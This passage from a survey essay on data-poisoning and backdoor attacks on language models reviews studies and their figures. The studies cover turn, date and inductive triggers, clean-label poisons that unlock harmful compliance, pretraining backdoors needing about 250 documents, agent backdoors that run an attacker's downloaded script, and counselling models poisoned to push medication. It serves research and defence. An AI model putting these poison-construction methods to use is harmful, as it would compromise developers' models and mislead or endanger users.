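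*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that is active on exactly the turns the attacker has chosen, whatever the user writes. The paper also gives a stricter version that requires a certain kind of message on that turn. An assistant with the simple version might recommend the saucepan to every user in its fourth answer. There is no suspicious text to find, and tests that consist of single questions never reach the fourth turn, but a tester who holds long conversations will see the behaviour every time.

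In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the trigger is in one of the assistant's earlier answers. The model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so a phrase it wrote in its second answer can change its fifth. Filters that check only what users type will miss this trigger.

### Dates and events

A date trigger can be a plain string, as in "Current year: 2031. How long do I boil an egg?", which teaches the model little more than a fixed sentence would. Imu and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which the stated year switched a model between benign and malicious behaviour. A year is less suspicious than a sentence about canoes, because developers often put the date in an assistant's instructions. It also lets the attacker choose when the behaviour will start.

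A trigger can also be news from after the model's training data ends, as in "Now that the 2031 chess champion has retired, how long do I boil an egg?" This trigger is more demanding because the model must distinguish such news from events in its training data. Liu and colleagues list future events among the triggers researchers have used. Before release, testers cannot use real news from after the release date, but they can invent some. As the months pass, more users will mention recent events and unknowingly activate the backdoor.

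### Poisons that look harmless

In the attacks described so far, someone who read the poisoned examples closely would usually find something wrong with the answers. Fendley and colleagues call a poison "clean-label" if a human reader would judge every altered example to be correct.

Kong and colleagues built such a poison to make models comply with harmful requests. Each poisoned example consisted of a trigger, an innocent question and a helpful answer. The models learned to cooperate when they saw the trigger, even on harmful questions that were not in the data. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 500 examples, 50 of them poisoned, after a safety filter had removed anything suspicious. With the trigger, the models complied with between 69 and 87 per cent of 120 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with less than 5 per cent without it.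 After the same filtering, poisons that contained openly harmful answers had success rates of at most 17 per cent.

Kong and colleagues' attack needed a longer trigger than usual, which makes the poisoned prompts easier to spot, and it succeeded less often when they poisoned less than 10 per cent of the data. Its measured success rate on Llama-3-8B was 100 per cent with a rule-based judge but 87 per cent with GPT-4o as the judge, presumably because some answers were not refusals but contained nothing harmful.

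The abstract of *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025), which appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), describes a model that the researchers fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds. The model began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century on other subjects too, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him uniquely, but the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved against its developers' intentions on many subjects.

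Betley and colleagues use the term inductive backdoor for a case where the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot hero of *Terminator 2*. Despite this training, when they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the first film's villain, a robot of the same type. Presumably the model recognised the character and inferred the rest from what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

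A filter that looks for bad examples would find none in such data, and Betley and colleagues warn that filtering may not prevent the effect. But they also call this kind of generalisation unpredictable, which is a problem for attackers too, because someone who can slip a few examples into a company's data usually can't train the company's model first to see which persona results.

### Gradual activation

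Most backdoors show their full target behaviour as soon as the condition is met. Imu and colleagues built one that worsens in four stages, depending on how many of eight ordinary words have appeared in a user's requests. After one or two, the model still reasons correctly. After three or four, it leaves out a necessary step. After five or six, its reasoning contains an error but the final answer is right. After seven or eight, both the reasoning and the answer are wrong. Someone who checked only the final answers would not notice a problem before this last stage.

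They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 1,800 examples for each of three reasoning tasks. On average across the models, the intended behaviour appeared in 76 to 99.5 per cent of answers, depending on the task and the stage. The percentages for two of the tasks are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each was tested on about 30 problems. The stages were less distinct on an unfamiliar task. Models trained on one set of logic problems produced the second stage in only 7 to 13 per cent of answers on a different set.

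In this attack, a separate program counts the eight words and inserts a hidden token into the model's input to select the stage. That token is the model's trigger and works much like a rare word. Because the program controls the gradual progression, an attacker must have access to the software that runs the assistant as well as to its training.

### Model size, poisoning rates and test prompts

Nearly all these experiments used models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. Hao and colleagues found their attack more successful on Vicuna-7B than on TinyLlama-1.1B. Yan and colleagues tested models of up to 65 billion weights, using a fine-tuning method that updates only a small set of added weights. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0 per cent at 7 billion weights to 40.5 per cent at 65 billion. But when the attack aimed to make the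 model add an extra line to computer code, a 13-billion model was harder to poison than a 7-billion one. The gap between Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B on the rare word is larger than any of these differences, so size may matter less than how developers trained the model.

The amount of poison is another reason for caution. Kim and Lee's 20 per cent poisoning rate would require about 420,000 examples in a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's, more than WildChat contributes to that set. An outsider could much more realistically supply the 52 examples that Yan and colleagues used, but those made up 0.1 per cent of a small dataset and would be about 0.0025 per cent of Olmo 3's.

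Fixed test sets can also make a backdoor look more effective than it would be in use. Yan and colleagues generated their test instructions with the same ChatGPT procedure as their poisoned ones, although they removed close matches. Real users make spelling mistakes, change the subject and refer to people by nicknames, so a trigger that works on tidy prompts may fail on many of theirs. A few hundred prompts also cannot show that a backdoor stays hidden. If none of 200 ordinary prompts activates it, the true rate of accidental activation could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, enough for many users to notice.

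### Target behaviours

Fendley and colleagues sort target behaviours the same way as triggers. A concrete task is a fixed change to the output, such as inserting a particular word, and a meta-task is any output that fits a description, such as containing an insult. Concrete tasks are easier to score, but most of the more damaging behaviours are meta-tasks.

Souly and colleagues used gibberish as the target output, which is the easiest kind to recognise because a user who receives it knows at once that something has gone wrong. The model needs no new knowledge to produce it. Gibberish can disable an assistant but not mislead anyone.

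A model that complies with a harmful request uses knowledge it already has. The poison only needs to overcome the model's tendency to refuse, which helps explain why 50 harmless examples were enough for Kong and colleagues. The person who benefits from the answer knows the trigger and has no reason to report the answer, so the developer may not hear about it.

A biased opinion reaches people who did not ask for it. A single negative answer about a politician could be fair, so the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many answers with those of a clean model. Even a clean model's sentiment varies widely by topic. The one in Yan and colleagues' experiments was positive about Biden in 82.5 per cent of its answers and negative about Trump in 35.5 per cent.

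These experiments provide less evidence about false facts, which are easier to check than opinions if the user thinks of checking. Hao and colleagues list false answers among the targets they did not try. The closest case is the last stage of Imu and colleagues' attack, where the model gets school mathematics problems wrong. This differs from inventing a side effect of a medicine, because anyone can check a sum.

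Insecure code can cause harm long after the conversation ends, when someone runs the program. Yan and colleagues used a virtual prompt to instruct the model to insert a harmless stand-in, a line that prints the word "pwned!", into Python code. With 520 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 39.6 per cent of answers to a standard set of programming problems, but in only 3 per cent of answers about Java. This attack needed about ten times as many examples as the attack on Biden to have any effect, perhaps because the line could go anywhere in the program and was unrelated to the task. The poisoned model solved slightly more of the problems than the clean one, 12.8 per cent compared with 9.8, so a developer who checked only whether the programs worked would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

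## Experiments that poison pretraining data

Most of the backdoors in the previous section came from fine-tuning data. An outsider can get poison into pretraining data more easily, but the attack has to work even though the poison is a tiny part of the corpus and the developer trains the model further before anyone uses it. Such attacks are also expensive to test, because researchers have to train a new model for each version of the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first to train models on poisoned pretraining data and follow the effects through to a finished chatbot.

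### Four attacks with 0.1 per cent of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1 per cent of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison placed at random positions. They then turned each model into a chatbot through supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, both on clean data. They called an attack persistent if, after both steps, the poisoned model still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned model that had gone through the same training.

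The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker would not know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, so Zhang and colleagues used the formats of five other chat models rather than the one used in their own post-training. Any backdoor therefore had to carry over to a format that the poisoned documents did not contain.

The gibberish attack was the most effective. In the poisoned chats, a user's message ended with a trigger string and the assistant replied with random characters. After post-training, the poisoned models answered up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts with gibberish. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as those of the clean models.

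Another backdoor made the assistant repeat its whole prompt, which would let an attacker steal a company's hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest share of the prompt that leaked in ten attempts and compared it with what a carefully worded request could extract from a clean model. The backdoor leaked less than the request did on the smallest model and more on the larger ones.

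The attack on the models' beliefs needed no trigger. The poisoned chats favoured one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers over Epson printers, and gave the wrong answer to 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. On new wordings of these questions, the finished chatbots favoured the attacker's side more often than clean ones did, by at most about 25 percentage points. That effect is modest for the amount of poisoned data, since 100 million tokens spread evenly over 100 comparisons would be a million for each. The test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it did not measure how often users would receive the attacker's answer.

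Only the jailbreaking attack failed. Its trigger was meant to make the assistant comply with harmful requests, but the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than the clean ones. The models could not produce the behaviour reliably even before safety training, so that training did not cause the failure. With the trigger present, they often wrote repetitive nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaking takes more examples to learn than producing gibberish or repeating a prompt, because the model has to write a coherent answer to a question it has not seen. The models were also trained on just 5 per cent of the text used in a full training run for this type of model, so a more capable model might learn the behaviour.

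Zhang and colleagues then reduced the gibberish poison in tenfold steps. A rate of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent. Even 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, these results could not show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed amount.

### 250 documents at every size

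Souly and colleagues separated the two possibilities by giving larger models more data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. They ran each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for 72 models in total.

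A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test the attack, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 passages and measured how much the perplexity of the continuation rose. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model gives to the average token, and it is very high for gibberish. They counted an increase of 50 as a success.

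With either 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every size of model, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. Models of different sizes learned the behaviour after about the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had been trained on far more clean text by then.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the arithmetic is:

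- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 per cent of the training data
- 0.1 per cent of 260 billion = 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents

An attacker who aimed to poison 0.1 per cent of this corpus would therefore prepare about 600 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed. Zhang and colleagues' earlier results are compatible with a fixed amount of poison being enough. They found a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens but did not claim one with 100,000. Souly and colleagues failed with 168,000 and succeeded with 420,000.

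### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Because full training runs would have cost too much, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a version its developers had saved halfway through training and published. In the poisoned texts, the 300 tokens after the trigger were a German translation of the original English.

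Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in one batch, the group of examples a model processes before it adjusts its weights, made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

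They also gave fully poisoned batches to three versions of Pythia that had already read 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. All three learned to switch languages after about four poisoned batches. A formula fitted to these results is

success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β),

where β appears to be the number of fully poisoned batches. It gives about 0.5 per cent for no poison, 48 per cent after two batches and 90 per cent after four. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, but it varied only by a factor of four in this test, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

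Pythia's batches contain 1,024 examples each, so four batches hold about 4,100, roughly 16 times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Packing the examples into so few batches probably accounts for part of that difference. Even so, 250 documents were enough for one behaviour under one arrangement of the data, and other behaviours may need many more.

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text only, the backdoor faded slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to explain the pattern. Pythia also became less likely to respond to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a backdoor planted early may be weaker but harder to discover by accident. The clean training lasted at least 1,700 batches, little more than 1 per cent of Pythia's full training. If a real model's last poisoned document came halfway through training,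 the backdoor would have much longer to fade. The gibberish experiment did not test this, because its poisoned documents were spread over the whole training run.

### Do larger training sets make attacks easier?

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays almost the same. That number may stay steady because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the poison's smaller share of the data. The choice of trigger probably matters too. Ordinary web text almost never contains the trigger string, so more clean data gives the model almost no examples of normal behaviour after it.

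This may not hold in general, since the target behaviour was simple. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. Jailbreaking is harder to measure at that stage because a model without safety training will usually continue a harmful prompt with or without a trigger. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that they do, as jailbreaking failed even with 100 times as many poisoned tokens as gibberish needed.

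Commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite one very large model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 42 times as many as the largest model in this experiment. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents would be about 0.000004 per cent of the tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant while the training data grew more than twentyfold, so it may remain constant beyond that range, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

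Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The full run that Zhang and colleagues approximated would use about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per weight for a model with 7 billion weights. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 per weight, and only for their two smallest models.

The most serious gap is that none of the 72 models was trained into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an attack that survives realistic post-training. Their one test of whether a pretraining backdoor would survive suggests that it might not. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and its rate of switching to German after the trigger fell almost to zero.

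That result is less general than it looks, because the fine-tuning taught the opposite of the target behaviour. Safety training opposes a jailbreak backdoor in the same way, by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary post-training has no examples of what to do after a meaningless string, which may be why the gibberish backdoor survived in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

A LessWrong post on pretraining poisoning suggests that poisoned pretraining data could instead supply background knowledge, such as whose interests the model should serve. An attacker would then need less post-training data, and less conspicuous data, to produce the behaviour. This would suit an attacker with access to both stages, which is a much stronger position than being able to publish web pages.

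### Secrets that never appear in the training data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt even though neither appeared in the training data, so a developer who searched the data for either would find nothing. They intended the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but they point out that attackers could use it to plant biases or vulnerabilities.

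The method relies on the fact that each passage pushes a model's weights in a particular direction during training. Let s be the direction that would make the secret response more likely after the secret prompt, and pᵢ the direction in which the i-th poisoned passage pushes the weights. Bouaziz and colleagues looked for passages that maximise

cos(s, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

which equals 1 when the combined push of the passages has the same direction as the push from the secret. Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so an ordinary optimisation method does not work on them directly. The researchers therefore adjusted the probabilities of the tokens at each position and then drew the actual text from those probabilities.

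The researchers computed the poison passages on one model and tested them on new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. The new models were trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens, of which about 0.003 per cent were poison. The secrets were random tokens from a vocabulary of 49,136, and a token counted as correct if it was among the model's 20 most probable predictions. A model trained without the poison would succeed about 0.04 per cent of the time. With five-token responses, the largest model scored 100 per cent, the middle one 80 per cent and the smallest 20 per cent.

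This measure is more lenient than requiring the model to write the secret, although Bouaziz and colleagues also show examples in which the model wrote it. The scores stayed the same after they trained the models on another billion clean tokens. However, those tokens came from the same kind of text as the pretraining data and included none of the fine-tuning or safety training that assistants usually receive.

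"Winter Soldier" doesn't settle the main doubts about the 250-document result. Its models are smaller, and a random sequence is at least as simple a target as gibberish. The paper does report that reaching a certain amount of poison seems to matter more than the poison's share of the data, which agrees with Souly and colleagues. A quality filter can easily remove the poisoned passages because they are jumbled text.

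### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic target behaviour and more realistic post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, and tried to make them run an attacker's command that downloads a script from a fixed web address and executes it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so the same backdoor could be used to delete files one month and steal passwords the next.

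Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with up to 0.1 per cent poison. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and, finally, reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results. They trained each main configuration three times.

One trigger was a rare string of ten East Asian full stops, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such paths might occur naturally on the company's own computers, so the attacker would not need to contact the agent.

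The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were imitation chats in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, much like the documents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Declarations were ordinary technical documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact. A language model wrote them on 10,000 topics in 50 styles.

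Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts with declarations, compared with 3.2 per cent with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites an imitated response but leaves a false belief uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues had used only demonstrations for jailbreaking, so that attack is worth repeating with declarations.

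The table gives the average results for declarations after all post-training.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path: at least once in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path: per attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string: per attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

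Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figures per attempt are more informative for one user making one request. By that measure, the risk from the rare string is under 2 per cent even for the largest model.

Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate over 32 attempts was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference optimisation and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Clean models never produced the command, so the poison must have caused it. Poisoned models did not produce it on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and their general abilities matched those of clean models.

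It is less certain how much the file-path backdoor depends on the company's name. The test prompts for this trigger were all requests to set something up, and one asked for a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is already a natural response to such requests. For the rare-string tests, Hu and colleagues left out download and installation requests because these might act as triggers themselves. They report no control in which a setup request contained another company's path, so the agents may have responded partly to the setup request itself. This could also explain some of the large difference between the two triggers.

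The results with less poison are much weaker. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts, and in 0.07 per cent of all attempts. These documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiment. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues never saw the command in five runs that covered all three model sizes and both triggers. This is compatible with the findings of Souly and colleagues, who used longer documents and a simpler behaviour and tested before post-training, but 250 documents cannot serve as a general estimate of what an attacker needs.

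These runs also don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for a harder behaviour. When Hu and colleagues used 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string, and gave larger models more data, the success rates over 32 attempts were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent from the smallest model to the largest. The rates would have been similar if the effect were constant across model sizes, or risen if it grew with size. But each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied greatly between runs. In the main experiment, three runs of the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

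The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is stronger, because it comes from repeated runs in which every model was trained on the same amounts of text and poison. But it covers only three model sizes, the largest less than a third the size of the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but call this an open question. They also note that many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and that its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

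Souly and colleagues explicitly say they did not show that pretraining backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference optimisation, although Hu and colleagues credit them with having done so. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of survival for backdoors that output gibberish, as do Hu and colleagues for backdoors that output a fixed command. Neither study shows that a backdoor can survive if its output has to adapt to the situation, for example by inserting a different security flaw into each program an agent edits.

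### Medical misinformation without a trigger

False information in training data can do harm without a trigger if people ask about the subject. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by planting false medical information in the Pile. They found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model.

The argument that only the number of poisoned documents matters may not apply to false medical claims. Clean text almost never mentions a rare trigger, but it contains many true statements about medicine, and a larger corpus probably contains more of them. False claims about a common treatment therefore compete with accurate ones. In Yan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, adding unbiased examples about Joe Biden weakened the bias they had planted. If pretraining works the same way, changing what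 a model says about a well-known subject would take more poisoned documents as the corpus grows.

Some medical subjects would be easier targets than others. The supplement to the medical study counts how often the Pile mentions various medical terms. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. Most of the mentions came from PubMed, a database of biomedical research that outsiders cannot edit as they can a wiki. If an attacker planted false claims about an obscure medicine, the training data would contain less accurate text to counter them, and users would also find them harder to recognise as false.

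## Experiments that poison instruction and dialogue data

A fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so a few dozen poisoned examples can make up a noticeable share of it. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed that an attack could work with about a hundred. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned instruction examples gave a phrase of the attacker's choice a negative polarity. If the phrase were the name of a film, the poisoned model would tend to treat text about the film as unfavourable, whatever the text said.

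Wan and colleagues attacked T5, an early language model that turns one piece of text into another, so their result is now mainly of historical interest. They also did not establish whether a hundred examples would still be enough in a much larger dataset. Souly and colleagues point out that neither this study nor several later ones measured how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

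### A fixed number of examples

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when they end with a three-word trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant that already refused harmful requests, on three kinds of example: ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which harmful requests ended with the trigger and received harmful answers. The data always contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, which taught the model to keep refusing when the trigger was absent.

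When the researchers increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack needed almost the same number of poisoned examples. A formula fitted to the results is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80 per cent, it gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The poisoning rate falls from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent, yet the attacker needs only four more examples.

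The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, unrelated to the trigger or to harmful requests. As in the pretraining experiments, training on this data created little pressure to unlearn the backdoor.

GPT-3.5-turbo followed the same pattern when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switched the answer to German succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended much more on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. An outside attacker can't choose the learning rate and usually won't know it.

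The attack on Llama also depended on the order of the data, and worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered at random. When they all came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. When they all came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not. Developers commonly shuffle their data, which gives the attacker the most favourable order.

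Souly and colleagues also checked whether poisoning had damaged one of the Llama models in other ways. They had trained it on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and it complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't. Its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 95 per cent before fine-tuning to 75 per cent afterwards. But a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored only 50 per cent, so a developer who noticed the drop would have no particular reason to suspect poison.

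### Model size and attacks on a single task

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison at this stage. *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) concluded that they are, and Souly and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of size among 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights.

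Sun and colleagues attacked one task at a time, without a separate trigger. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. Each poisoned example paired a creative writing task, such as composing a poem from a title, with an answer that mentioned an item the attacker had chosen. The item was a year, an animal, a person or a place such as Guatemala. After training, the model was meant to mention the item in its own poems and nowhere else. These items were harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to place a brand name in shopping advice.

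The item appeared in an average of 38.8 per cent of poems across all the models and 16 variants of the attack. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70 per cent, but only with the variant that worked best on each. The averages for two story-writing tasks were lower, at 22.0 and 12.3 per cent. The item appeared in an average of 0.47 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks.

Sun and colleagues' attack succeeded more often when each poisoned poem repeated a fixed item. The average success rate was 57.7 per cent with five mentions and 26.0 per cent with one. Longer answers were harder to poison. With a single mention, success fell from 33.7 per cent for answers of about 100 words to 11.4 per cent for answers of about 1,000.

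Some models learned a category, not just the examples in the poisoned data. In one variant, any year from a list of 56 counted as a success. The ten poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, and 82 per cent of the years in their answers had not appeared in the poison. When the category was people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three names in the poison. A developer who noticed an odd preference for years in the answers could therefore search the training data for most of those years without finding the poison.

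Two features of the set-up help explain why ten examples had such a large effect. The clean examples came from other tasks, so the poisoned poems were the only examples of their task that the model received. The model was also trained on each poem six times, whereas Souly and colleagues trained their Llama models on each poisoned example once.

Most of the experiments used LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Average success was 43.1 per cent with LoRA but 4.7 per cent when Sun and colleagues trained all the weights. They suggest that the poison has more influence when fewer weights are trained. However, their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and the evidence from GPT-3.5-turbo suggests that this alone would make poisoning easier. The difference could therefore come from the number of weights trained, the learning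 rate or both.

The absence of a size effect is also less clear than it looks. Sun and colleagues grouped the models into three size classes and pooled several families, which could hide a trend within one family. On the poem task, the average for Qwen-2 rose from 30.1 per cent at 3 billion weights to 52.2 per cent at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6 per cent at 32 billion. The average for Qwen-3 also rose with size, while that for Gemma-2 fell slightly. Sun and colleagues also targeted different behaviours from Bowen and colleagues. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) classes the poisoning that Bowen and colleagues studied among attacks that weaken a model's safety training in general. Learning to mention a year in a poem may not depend on size in the same way.

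### Counselling that leads to medication

A counsellor's influence builds up over a conversation, so a test that stops after one answer can miss much of the harm. Xia and colleagues therefore studied how a poisoned counselling model behaves in the messages after the trigger. The attackers are the colluding client and counsellor mentioned earlier, and their trigger is a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate". Once the developer has trained the model on their dialogues, the assistant may steer any real client who uses the phrase towards medication.

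Xia and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on each of two Chinese counselling datasets, PsyDT and PsyDial. They built three attacks and added 100 to 500 poisoned dialogues.

In the direct attack, the first answer after the trigger should recommend an antidepressant by name. To write the poison, the researchers took dialogues in which a client expressed despair and replaced the expression with the trigger. GPT-4o then produced eight versions of the counsellor's next answer, each with a recommendation worked into it. They kept the version r with the highest value of

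cos(φ(r), φ(s)) / (ε + ‖φ(u) − 2φ(r) + φ(u′)‖² + δ(r, r₀)).

Here φ converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, s is the intended recommendation, u and u′ are the client's messages before and after the answer, and r₀ is the original answer. The numerator is high when r expresses the recommendation. The squared term is low when the meaning of r lies midway between the client's two messages, so that the client's next message still makes sense. The term δ measures how much the wording has changed, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without this selection step, success in one setting fell only from 84.3 to 76.1 per cent, so most of the success came from GPT-4o's rewriting.

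The three-stage attack spreads the recommendation over three answers. The counsellor first comforts the client without mentioning medication, then raises treatment in general terms, and finally names a medicine. The attack succeeds only if all three answers occur in that order. In the poisoned dialogues, the client accepts each step, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on real clients responding in roughly the same way.

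In the open-ended attack, the client may say anything. GPT-4o wrote 15 exchanges for each poisoned dialogue by playing three roles: a planner who worked towards the medication goal, a counsellor who carried out the plan, and a client who didn't know the goal and might resist. The planner's instructions prohibited naming specific medicines. The success rate is the share of the model's answers, over 15 turns, that guide the client towards professional assessment, therapy, a doctor or medication.

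The table gives the results with 500 poisoned dialogues. Its last column shows how often a clean model met the open-ended criterion when it continued the same conversations.

| Dataset and model | Direct | Three-stage | Open-ended | Open-ended, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyDT, Llama3 | 84.3% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.7% |
| PsyDT, Qwen2 | 91.8% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 67.3% |
| PsyDial, Llama3 | 85.1% | 56.7% | 92.9% | 43.4% |
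| PsyDial, Qwen2 | 82.1% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 58.3% |

The success rates of different attacks are not comparable, because each defines success differently. The direct attack gives the clearest result, because clean models never named an antidepressant in these tests and poisoned models hardly ever did so without the trigger. In the three-stage attack, the models passed the first stage in at least 91.8 per cent of conversations, but this is weak evidence of poisoning, because any good counsellor would comfort a desperate client. Most failures came in the later stages, when the model had to bring up treatment and then name a medicine.

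Much of the open-ended success would have occurred without poison, because the criterion counts suggestions of therapy or a doctor, and a sensible counsellor might well make either to someone in despair. Poisoning raised the success rate by 8 to 50 percentage points over the clean model. These figures also do not measure how often the model steered clients towards medication in particular, which was the attacker's goal.

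The difference was largest at the start of the conversation. For Llama3 on PsyDT, it averaged 56 points over the first three answers and 5 points over the last five. For Qwen2 on the same dataset, it fell from 40 points to slightly below zero. The clean model's rate rose as the conversation went on, probably because the client and counsellor were already discussing treatment by then.

This comparison may understate the harm. At every turn, the clean model continued a conversation that the poisoned model had already steered toward treatment. It might have raised the subject less often if it had held its own conversation from the start. The PsyDT figures have another weakness, because GPT-4o scored the poisoned answers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored the clean ones.

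### Five hundred dialogues or half a per cent

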